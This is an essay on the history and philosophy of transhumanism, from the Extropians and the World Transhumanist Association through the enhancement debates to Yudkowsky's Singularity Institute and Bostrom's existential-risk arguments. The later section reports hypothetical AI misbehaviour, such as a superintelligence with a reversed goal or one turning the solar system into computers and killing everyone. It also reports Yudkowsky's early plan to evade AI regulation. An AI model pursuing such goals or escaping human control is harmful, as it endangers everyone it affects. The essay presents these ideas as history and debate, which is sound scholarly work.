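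The initials spelled BEST DO IT SO. Under the last heading, More wrote that people were "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a network of independent agents trading with one another. Like Hayek, he rejected central planning by experts. His reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and Julian Simon's book on resources. According to the Ottawa Citizen (1995), he also wanted the air to have private owners. But air moves between properties, so somebody would still have to make and enforce rules about what people put into it.

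In 1996 members of the list argued about what counts as spontaneous. Finney pointed out that in some sense everything people do is spontaneous, so governments might qualify too. This is a serious problem for the principle, because the British constitution includes taxes and police even though nobody designed it as a whole. The debate led More to reconsider the principle, and in October 1998 he told the list that he had replaced Spontaneous Order with "Open Society".

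*The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) added Self-Direction and Rational Thinking, bringing the headings to seven, so More gave up his acronym. He now favoured the rule of law and wrote that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of open society, though not under a theocracy or a dictatorship. He credited "an effective economic system", rather than "the market price system", with encouraging conservation. He also dropped a sentence saying some Extropians expected a singularity. More still opposed coercion and central planning, but a social democrat could now accept most of the text.

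### The magazine, the institute and the list

The magazine published seventeen issues between 1988 and 1996 and then moved to the web, according to Reboil's *Extropy*. By then it had several thousand subscribers, according to *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992, but Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990. Farman reports that many of its members came from the L5 movement. The institute held conferences from 1994, but Bostrom thinks its email list mattered more, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s.

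Some members enjoyed treating the group like a club. The Observer (1995) described their special handshake, their greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and their new names. More was born Max O'Connor, and Bell wrote as Tom Morrow.

The most consequential discussions were about money. A 1993 issue, whose contents survive in Neural's *Extropy n.2*, carried an article by Finney on electronic cash. David Chaum, a cryptographer, had shown how a bank could issue digital coins without being able to trace them. A customer picks a serial number *m* and disguises it by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is a random number and *e* is the bank's public key. The bank signs the disguised number by raising it to a secret power *d*, chosen so that (*r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *r*. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number. The customer receives *m*ᵈ*r* and divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, which is the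 bank's signature on a number the bank has never seen. Anyone can check the coin by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m* again.

Chaum's scheme still needed a bank to keep a list of spent coins. Bitcoin replaced that list with a public record kept by many computers. In January 2009, Finney received the first bitcoin payment from its unknown inventor. Nick Szabo, who wrote four articles for *Extropy*, had designed a forerunner called bit gold. Bitcoin was the clearest practical success of More's faith in order without a central authority, though most bitcoin owners now rely on large exchanges that governments regulate.

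Robin Hanson used the magazine and the list to promote betting markets on scientific questions. If a ticket that pays a dollar when a claim proves true sells for 30 cents, traders collectively give the claim about a 30 per cent chance. Companies such as Polymarket and Kalshi now run such markets on elections and other events. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden at the time, later wrote a technical study with Bostrom at Oxford on copying brains into computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued on the list as a teenager and soon founded an institute to work on superintelligent AI.

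Goertzel admired the Extropians' energy but thought them callous, and quoted an exchange with Hans Moravec as evidence. When an interviewer said he would not compare failed lines of reptiles with people at the bottom of society, Moravec answered, "But I would." More had asked Extropians to be benevolent towards everyone who respected their rights, so Moravec was not stating their doctrine. But the Extropian principles did not require anyone to help people who could not afford the future they described.

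### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association early in 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of every political view and to win academic respectability for a movement that critics considered cultish. The Extropy Institute closed only in 2006, when its board called its mission "essentially completed", although Farman writes that its end led to the new association. For eight years the two organizations shared members and ideas. Max More, for example, contributed to the association's FAQ, on which more than fifty people commented.

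The association's other founding document was the Transhumanist Declaration, which has seven clauses in the 2002 text that Bostrom reprints. It differs most from the Extropian principles on risk. More left most decisions about danger to the person taking the risk, and in 1996 he promised to resist any state that tried to judge the safety of people's experiments on themselves. That position is reasonable for a drug that can harm only its user, but it doesn't help with a runaway assembler or an engineered virus, which could kill people who never agreed to any risk. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but didn't explain who would restrain the careless.

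The second clause of the Declaration calls for systematic research on future technologies and their long-term consequences. The fifth describes needless prohibition and the extinction of intelligent life as tragedies to avoid. The sixth calls for forums for rational debate and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". Bostrom and his colleagues therefore recognized that some risks require collective decisions, but they did not propose a body to make them.

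Neither document gives poor people a claim to enhancement. Max More wanted the same laws for rulers and ruled. The Declaration's fourth clause recognizes a moral right to extend one's abilities "for those who so wish", but that right is of little use to people who can't pay for the treatments. The seventh clause extends concern to all beings that can feel, including animals and artificial minds. The Transhumanist FAQ goes further on access, defining transhumanism partly by the aim of making enhancement technologies "widely available".

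The two documents also differ less about the state than the groups' reputations suggest. The Declaration favours openness over bans in its third clause and states in its last that transhumanism supports no party or political programme. More had already moved most of the way to this position in his principles of 1998, the year the association began.

### Libertarians, social democrats and parties

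James Hughes, an American sociologist who became one of the association's leaders, thought neutrality was not enough. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued for "democratic transhumanism". He wanted governments to test enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone, while leaving people free to control their own bodies. Libertarians such as Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, answered that the free market would better protect the right to enhancement.

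Both sides opposed bans, so they disagreed mainly about who would pay and who would check safety. The spread of mobile phones supports Bailey's view, because competition brought them to poor countries within about twenty years. HIV drugs are a better comparison, since an enhancement would probably be a medicine. Competition between Indian manufacturers greatly reduced their price, but most African patients received the drugs only once governments and foreign donors paid. This suggests that markets can make a treatment cheap without bringing it to everyone who would benefit.

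In the association's own surveys in the 2000s, more members identified as left-wing than as libertarian. Respondents were self-selected and were not necessarily the members with money. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. Hughes later wrote that libertarians and people who expected a singularity pushed the left off its board around 2009, and that the investor Peter Thiel helped them become dominant. Farman also describes anti-government individualism as the dominant tendency in Silicon Valley, though he mentions black, transgender and anarchist versions of transhumanism.

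A few transhumanists have run for office. Natasha Vita-More, an artist who later married More and became president of the Extropy Institute, won a local Green Party seat in Los Angeles in 1992. She left after a year because she found the party too preoccupied with the environment. In 2014 the writer Zoltan Istvan announced that he would run for president of the United States for a new Transhumanist Party. He toured the country in a coffin-shaped bus to draw attention to death. He later ran for office as a Libertarian and as a Republican, which suggests that the Transhumanist Party had little to offer candidates. The party claimed 880 members in 2019, although membership is free.

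Germany's Party for Health Research, which campaigned almost entirely for research on the diseases of old age, did better by avoiding the word "transhumanism". It won about 0.2 per cent of the German vote in the 2019 European election, far too little for a seat, but the result suggests that voters find longer, healthier lives easier to support than a posthuman future.

Humanity+ and the American party have survived into the mid-2020s with small budgets. The Foresight Institute is more active and now also funds work on AI safety. Max More still argues for his views in a newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, which included his essay "The Non-Singular Singularity" in 2025.

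### Outside the English-speaking world

The French Transhumanist Association, which calls itself Technoprog, has sided with Hughes since its founding in 2010. In 2014 it hosted a conference in Paris where participants issued a "technoprogressive" declaration calling for both enhancement and social justice. Its members want France's universal public health insurance to pay for treatments against ageing, as it already does for other medicine. Because they are asking the state to extend an existing service, they have had less reason than American transhumanists to be hostile to government.

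Italian transhumanists disagreed about their movement's intellectual origins. The sociologist Riccardo Campa founded their association in 2004, and one of its leading members, the lawyer Stefano Vaj, wanted a transhumanism inspired by Nietzsche and the European New Right. Vaj could also cite Italian forerunners such as the Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, later an ally of Mussolini. In 1910 Marinetti had imagined a "multiplied man" merged with machines, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism*. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks transhumanism has at least as much in common with the liberal John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche, because it values individual liberty and the welfare of everyone. Campa defended political diversity as an asset, as long as members put transhumanism before their other loyalties. Critics accused the association of tolerating fascist ideas, and some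 Italian transhumanists organized separately.

Vaj's position shows that someone can wish to surpass humanity without holding liberal values. Bostrom's founding documents had to add those values, and a national group could choose others.

In Japan the government has done more than any association. Its Moonshot research programme, launched in 2020, aims to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050. Its main method is the "cybernetic avatar", a remote-controlled robot or digital figure. By 2030 the programme aims to let one person operate ten avatars on a single task as quickly and accurately as they could operate one. Officials present this as a way for old, disabled or busy people to keep working as the country's labour force shrinks. An Extropian would recognize the technology, but its planners want it to serve the national economy.

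Chinese scholars have discussed enhancement more than they have organized to promote it. They can start from a Confucian teaching that Western transhumanists rarely use, that people receive their bodies from their parents and should not damage them. Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, argued in 2010 that children are gifts from their ancestors, and that this bond should help decide which genetic enhancements a family may accept. Max More would have rejected that condition, because he held that each person alone chooses their body and future.

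## The disputes over human enhancement

Most critics of transhumanism accept medicine that cures disease but object to going beyond it. Transhumanists call these critics bioconservatives because the critics think that enhancing human nature with technology threatens dignity, equality or other goods. Bostrom notes that they include both religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists, who had seldom been allies. Feminist and disability scholars object instead that transhumanists take one narrow idea of a good human being for granted.

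### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass, a physician at the University of Chicago who later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, wrote his best-known essay after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he thought that in crucial cases disgust expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He said that nobody can give a fully adequate argument against incest between a consenting father and daughter, or against eating human flesh, yet nobody doubts the horror of these acts for that reason. He therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who dismisses a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

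Kass's list also includes rape and murder, which are easy to give reasons against. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports the common reply that disgust evolved to protect people from things like spiders and is no basis for public policy. But sympathy evolved too, so the same argument would rule it out as well. The historical record is a better reply. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, so Kass's rule would have put the burden of proof on the couples. He needs a way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice, and the only one he offers is to give reasons, which then have to stand without the disgust.

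Kass did give reasons. He thought cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn procreation into manufacture and give parents a despot's power over the child. He also pointed out that Dolly's makers had transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. The first attempts on people would be experiments on children who could not consent, so nobody could ethically find out whether human cloning works. This is a strong objection now, but it would weaken if cloning became reliable in other mammals. Kass had raised some of his objections in 1972 against making babies without sex. Doctors have since helped to conceive more than ten million children through in vitro fertilization, and few people still find it disgusting.

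### Fukuyama on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried more about oppression than about disgust. He argued that liberal democracies grant everyone equal rights because all human beings share an essential quality he called Factor X. According to a review in The Christian Century, it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. The reviewer found the list thin and asked about faith, hope and love. Fukuyama feared that if engineers altered the traits that make up Factor X in some people, there would no longer be a basis for treating everyone as equals. In a 2004 essay, he asked what rights enhanced creatures would claim against those they had left behind. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he wanted to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning the species.

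In a passage that Macmillan's *Francis Fukuyama* reprints for students, Bostrom answered that a being can matter for its own sake without having a human essence. He thought moral progress had consisted largely of learning to ignore irrelevant differences. People already differ widely in reason and command of language, yet no democracy gives its cleverest citizens extra votes. If everyone above some minimum level of ability has equal rights, making some people cleverer takes no rights from the others, because they are still above the minimum.

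That answers Fukuyama's claim about what justifies equal rights, but he was also predicting how people would behave. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi made the same prediction more starkly. They expected that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might strike first, so they wanted to make inheritable genetic changes a crime against humanity. Bostrom denied that treatments for memory or health would lead to this. Clever people have not banded together to enslave the rest, but groups with a common ancestry and separate institutions have often enslaved outsiders. The danger therefore depends largely on whether enhanced people would marry, live and vote apart from everyone else. Wide access to enhancement would make such separation less likely, but IEET's *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* admits that most defenders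 of biotechnology have paid little attention to equality.

Fukuyama also stressed how complex the genome is. *All Too Human*, a review in *In These Times*, called this point devastating for his own thesis, because engineers who can't safely change complex traits can't create a superior caste. The evidence so far supports the review. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos by a genetic score would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Even so, American companies have begun to sell such tests.

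### Habermas and Sandel on the designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), asked how designed children would see their own lives. A woman whose parents pushed her into music can decide at twenty that they were wrong and give it up. If they had chosen her genes for music, she could not reject their plan in the same way, because it would be part of her body. Habermas thought she might no longer feel that she was the author of her own life. She also couldn't regard her parents as equals, since she could never do to them what they had done to her. He accepted genetic changes that prevent grave disease, because parents can safely assume the child would agree.

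Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, rejected arguments of this kind because no child chooses its own genes, which are left to chance if nobody designs them. This misses part of Habermas's point, which is that a designed child is subject to someone else's plan. The philosopher Nicholas Agar's answer works better. He would let parents choose only traits that improve a child's capacities without favouring one plan of life. A good memory is useful to both a violinist and a lawyer, and most children would presumably agree to have one. Habermas doubted even this, since a good memory is not always a blessing. But the same doubt would count against schools that train the memory, so his argument is strongest against parents who design a child for one career.

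Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard who served on Kass's council, thought the harm in designing children lay in the parents' attitude. He argued that parenthood teaches what the theologian William May called an "openness to the unbidden", because people can't choose what their children will be like. Parents who design a child try to master something they should accept as a gift. If this attitude spread, Sandel expected people to become less humble and to be responsible for far more. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also expected people to feel less solidarity, because the rich share with the poor partly out of a sense that talent is luck.

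Defenders of enhancement point out that parents already buy tutors and tennis camps. Sandel agreed that enhancement resembles this kind of parenting, and disapproved of both. His position is harder to defend where he praises healing. American regulators had approved growth hormone for healthy boys whose projected adult height was under five feet three inches. Of two equally short boys, one may lack the hormone and the other may have short parents. It is hard to see why treating the second boy would insult the gift of life if treating the first honours it. Religion doesn't clearly support Sandel's distinction, since Konner (2007), reviewing Sandel's later book in *Our Bodies, Our Choices*, observes that most religious traditions now regard medical progress as something like a duty.

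Sandel's fear for solidarity rests on a guess about psychology that he admitted was speculative. An enhanced child has done nothing to earn its genes, so it deserves its talents no more than an heir deserves a fortune. Sandel could reply that heirs often forget they did not earn their wealth. Denmark provides some evidence against his fear, since it has offered every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome since 2004 and still pays generously for the care of people who have it. However, screening for one condition is a small step compared with choosing a child's talents.

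### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that many people oppose enhancement out of status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever is already in place. They cited a survey in which two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had and 5.7 per cent preferred what the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable service.

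To test for status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord take someone who thinks that raising everyone's intelligence with a safe, cheap treatment would do more harm than good, and ask whether lowering it would do good. Almost everyone says no. The objector must therefore believe that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values has few such points, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the present average were one of them, so the objector needs to explain why it is. If no explanation is available, Bostrom and Ord conclude that the objection probably comes from bias.

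They consider four possible explanations:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. But it selected for reproduction, not happiness, and under conditions that no longer hold. A larger brain once needed scarce food and made birth more dangerous, and farming and caesarean sections have reduced both costs.
- Change is expensive. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, for instance, but they would pay that cost once and the benefits would last.
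- The results are uncertain. But they may also be better than anyone expects. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or literature.
- Perhaps people have no duty to create better-off people, only to benefit those who will exist anyway. But nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly duller, which suggests that becoming slightly cleverer would benefit people who already exist.

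A second version, the double reversal test, takes all four into account. Suppose a poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anybody would add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without the poison, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that such an enhancement would have been good too.

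The reversal test shifts the burden of proof without showing that any particular enhancement is good. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably fail, because it would mean rebuilding houses and cars for no obvious benefit. They also admit an exception for equality. Someone of average welfare becomes unequal to others by moving either up or down, so equality is at a local optimum there. The test also does not deal directly with rights. Bostrom and Ord are too quick to infer that a person who changes their mind after taking the test was biased before, since a clever argument can also mislead people.

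Kass's council did run into the problem. Its report *Beyond Therapy* warned that much longer lives might be worth less and also rejected shorter ones, but never explained why the present length should be about right. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that Sandel may pass their test, because he wants parents to have less control over their children than they have now. Kass had already answered a similar challenge from a friend, who asked whether he would defend asexual reproduction if people had always reproduced that way. He replied that without sex there could have been no human life at all, because desire for another being is the root of love and society. That is at least the kind of explanation the test demands, though it concerns sex rather than intelligence.

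G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, suggested a different way to resist enhancement. In "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011 after his death, he argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something a little better. His view had circulated before then. The philosopher Harry (2007), in *The Case Against Perfection*, called himself "conservative in Cohen's sense" and was inclined to agree with Sandel before he opened Sandel's book.

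Suppose raising intelligence would add 3 units of good and lowering it would remove 3, but either change would also destroy something worth 5 that people value as it is. Raising intelligence then has a net value of −2 and lowering it −8, so the present level is best because people already have it. This explanation is not among the four that Bostrom and Ord considered.

In the poisoned water example, people gain 3 and lose 5 when the poison disappears, so on these numbers they should put it back. A follower of Cohen could say that poisoning people is wrong whatever the total. But it seems more natural to admit that 5 was far too high, because someone who recovers from a concussion or learns Greek loses very little worth keeping. Cohen's argument is much stronger against replacing human beings with very different successors. Bostrom and Ord concede that their own test is less decisive for very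 large changes.

### Cyborgs, bodies and disability

Critical posthumanists doubt that there is one fixed human nature for bioconservatives to protect or transhumanists to improve. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, made the cyborg their emblem in "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985). She used the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine, to attack the habit of sorting the world into opposites such as human and animal or man and woman. When she wrote that she would "rather be a cyborg than a goddess", she was rejecting the view that women belong with nature and men with technology. She was describing how people already live, not proposing to upgrade them. Shulamith Firestone had been closer to the transhumanists in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), where she argued that women would be fully free only when machines could bear children.

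The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles began *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's robot surgeon, which copies a brain into a computer layer by layer. She wanted to know how anyone had come to find this plausible, and traced the idea to the engineer Claude Shannon. In Shannon's theory, a message carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, where *p* is the probability that the sender would choose it. A message chosen from eight equally likely ones carries three bits, whatever it means and whether it travels by telegraph or on paper. Shannon left out meaning and the physical medium to solve an engineering problem. Hayles objected that later writers treated minds as if they too were patterns that could exist without a body.

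Transhumanists answer that they are materialists and know that every pattern needs something to carry it. They claim only that a computer, perhaps with a robot body attached, could carry the pattern of a mind as well as a brain does. Hayles's history leaves open whether they are right, but it shows that they can't derive this claim from Shannon's theory, which doesn't identify the features of a brain that make up a person. Hormones, gut and muscles may matter a good deal.

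Rosi Braidotti, in *The Posthuman* (2013), argued that the "human" of European humanism was never neutral, because its model was a healthy, white, European man. In her view, transhumanists want to enhance that same man. They can reply that their Declaration extends concern to animals and artificial minds, and that reformers used humanist ideas to win rights for people this model had excluded. This is a good reply about who deserves moral concern, but it doesn't settle which traits are improvements.

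Disability scholars argue that how much a trait disadvantages someone can depend on the society around them. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, about one person in 155 was born deaf in the nineteenth century, and the anthropologist Nora Groce found that hearing islanders commonly used sign language too. Deafness was much less of a disadvantage there than on the mainland. A society could therefore improve lives by teaching everyone to sign instead of changing anyone's hearing. Gregor Wolbring, a Canadian biochemist and disability scholar, adds that each new enhancement raises the standard for normal ability, so healthy people who go without it begin to count as impaired.

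Anders Sandberg answered with "morphological freedom", the right to change one's body or to leave it alone. This right would protect a deaf adult who doesn't want an implant, but it helps less with children, who can't choose. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents should select the embryo likely to have the best life, though nobody should force them. His standard example is selecting an embryo without a gene that predisposes to asthma. His principle requires somebody to judge which life is better, and outsiders may judge badly. In Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger's 1999 study, 54 per cent of interviewees with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Asthma is easier to judge than deafness because it causes suffering however society is organised.

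### The dispute over Nietzsche

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that man is something to overcome and that the overman should take his place. Bostrom argued that Nietzsche meant personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, not technology, and that transhumanism is at least as close to John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche. The German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner disagreed in 2009, arguing that Nietzsche and the transhumanists share basic views, including that humanity is unfinished and that people should strive to exceed it. Max More wrote in 2010 that Nietzsche had directly influenced his own thinking.

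More's claim is about influence, so letters, drafts and reading lists could confirm it. He wrote the Extropian principles, so his testimony is good evidence about them, though he gave it twenty years later. It isn't evidence about Bostrom's association or about Julian Huxley, who drew his term "transhumanism" from a play by Eliot.

Sorgner's claim depends on a close reading of both Nietzsche and the transhumanists. A resemblance is not enough, because many thinkers have wanted people to surpass themselves. He would have to show that transhumanists are closer to Nietzsche than to the other obvious candidates. They are much closer to Condorcet on medicine and long life, but Nietzsche is a better match for their wish to keep growing, with no final state of perfection.

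Other critics say that nobody can consistently accept both transhumanism and Nietzsche's philosophy. Nietzsche asked his readers to imagine living the same life over and over for ever, with every pain repeated, and he admired anyone who would welcome this eternal recurrence. Someone who wants to abolish ageing seems to fail his test. Max More replied that a transhumanist can accept Nietzsche's idea of the overman without accepting eternal recurrence. This reply works only if the overman makes sense without eternal recurrence, which Nietzsche scholars still dispute. A simpler reply is that someone could fight death and still welcome living the same life again, since the fight would be part of that life.

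Suffering is a harder problem, because Nietzsche believed that the discipline of great suffering had produced everything that raised humanity. Max More, who wants people to grow by overcoming difficulties, could accept much of this, but David Pearce could not, because he wants to abolish suffering altogether.

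## From the Singularity Institute to longtermism and the AI laboratories

Most transhumanists hoped to improve human beings gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued on the Extropians' email list as a teenager, thought it would be faster to build a mind that surpassed people and let it decide what to do next. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for this purpose, but by 2003 he believed that his early designs would have killed everyone. He and Nick Bostrom then spent years warning about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some of the people they persuaded funded efforts to prevent a catastrophe, and others founded companies that now lead AI development.

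### Hurrying towards the singularity

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled reading a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. When he came to Vinge's prediction that history would reach a point beyond human understanding, he thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." At seventeen, he posted a message, *Sites* (1996), announcing a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

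He reasoned that if anything is worth doing, a superintelligence would be better than people at finding out what it is and doing it, and if nothing is, people would lose nothing by trying. He therefore concluded that people should build one soon and did not need to teach it right from wrong.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly. Anyone could use and change the core code, as with the Linux operating system. Businesses would use early versions to find bugs and write software more cheaply, which would give a whole industry a reason to improve them. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that somebody would otherwise destroy humanity with nanotechnology. He proposed that if governments tried to regulate AI, the project should resist the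 rules, evade them if that failed, and move to Australia or China if necessary.

Yudkowsky also hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for a nonprofit institute. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, supplied much of its early money. Yudkowsky soon gave up the open-source plan in favour of a small private team.

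### Friendly AI and a change of mind

A year later, Yudkowsky had begun to worry about the machine's goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and benefit people without harming them, however advanced the systems become. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved. In one of his examples, an AI asked to solve a famous mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone. He hoped that an AI could come to understand the complicated judgement that lets anyone who hears this story recognise that the AI behaved badly. Eric Drexler and Ben Goertzel praised the work.

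But he still assumed the project would succeed. In his September 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he had not felt failure was possible until late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 designs. He compared what he had intended to do to loading a gun, putting it to his own head and pulling the trigger.

Yudkowsky's old argument had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right goals by itself. But if a superintelligence is programmed to pick the action that produces the most value, reversing a single sign in the program will make it pick the action that produces the least. The altered machine predicts and plans just as well, so its intelligence doesn't determine its goal. Yudkowsky also thought that people could live with only a very small fraction of the possible goals. When other AI researchers told him he couldn't know their designs would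 fail, he compared them to people who ask how anyone can be sure they won't win the lottery.

The reversed sign shows that a hostile or indifferent superintelligence is possible, but not that one is likely, because designers don't choose goals at random. The probability depends on how people build the machine, and in 2002 nobody knew how they would build it.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied in the comments that he thought it would be hard to make an AI safe without a concrete design to work on. He also thought that making one safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in getting somewhere sooner unless the destination is good.

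### Summits, donors and a new name

In 2006 the Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford, with Ray Kurzweil as the main attraction and the investor Peter Thiel as a sponsor. The summits continued almost every year until 2012 and featured both Kurzweil's optimism and Yudkowsky's warnings. Thiel gave the institute more than a million dollars, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, became another large donor after reading Yudkowsky. They were the kind of rich technology supporters that had been hoped for, but their money now funded caution about AI.

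Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog sponsored by Bostrom's institute at Oxford, according to the page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts about common errors of reasoning, partly because he thought people who made them would never take the danger from AI seriously. In 2009 he founded the community blog LessWrong, where many later AI safety researchers first read these arguments. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two men's long disagreement about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

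Singularity University took over the summit in 2012, and in January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky explained on his website that the word "Singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that his work had little to do with Moore's law. Fisher and Severini doubt that people who dropped the movement's language also dropped its assumptions, and MIRI's example supports their view. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, as an enthusiast would, but gives the institute the aim of preventing such an explosion from causing a catastrophe.

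### Bostrom's bridge to existential risk

Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, reached a similar position through moral philosophy. In a 2002 paper he introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk that could either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. One group of these disasters was "crunches", in which people survive but can never become posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Because Bostrom measured the loss against this transhumanist hope, a peaceful world that stayed at the present human level for ever would count as an existential disaster, as extinction would. Toby Ord later used a broader definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which leaves open what that potential is.

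In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the technology writer James Martin. Its staff studied engineered diseases, superintelligence and the long-term future. The institute was in conflict for years with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring, and the university closed it in April 2024.

### The cost of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, each star might power 10⁴² calculations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷, or 10³⁸, simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds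 to 10²⁹ a second. If only biological people count and ten billion of them live around each star, each second of delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives. He took several of these numbers from earlier transhumanists, citing Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil.

So far this supports Yudkowsky's slogan of 1996, but Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than decades. If the supercluster stays habitable for a billion years, raising the chance that people ever settle it by one percentage point adds an average of ten million years of full settlement. A ten-year delay would mean 10³⁷ fewer lives, but a one-point cut in the risk of failure would save 10⁴³ on average, a million times as many. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should forget about speed and "Minimize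 existential risk!"

The argument works only if it is good to create happy people who would otherwise never exist, their happiness counts equally however many others there are and whenever they live, and a small change in probability matters in proportion to what is at stake. Bostrom thought that some discounting of the future would make no difference, but even a low steady rate can matter a great deal. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years later counts for about 1/23,000 as much. If the chance of success is one half, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about two years at that rate.

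Some people think that only those who exist now, or will exist whatever we do, matter. On that view, Bostrom wrote, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster comparable to world poverty and disease. But he also thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some people alive in 2003 would live to benefit from a singularity or from the end of ageing. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has to weigh speed against safety. For example, if superintelligence would end all death on arrival, each year of delay would mean about 60 million deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average, which would justify a delay of about sixteen months.

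The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out that Bostrom's numbers also depend on an unstated premise, that the risk of extinction will become very small and stay that way. If humanity instead faces a 10 per cent risk in every century, it can expect to survive only about nine more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about ten years, not ten million. Defenders often answer that people spread across many stars could not all die in one disaster. This is plausible for an asteroid but less so for a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them.

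### Effective altruists and the long term

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers, began separately from transhumanism and singularity thought. Toby Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009 to persuade people to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty, drawing mainly on Peter Singer's arguments.

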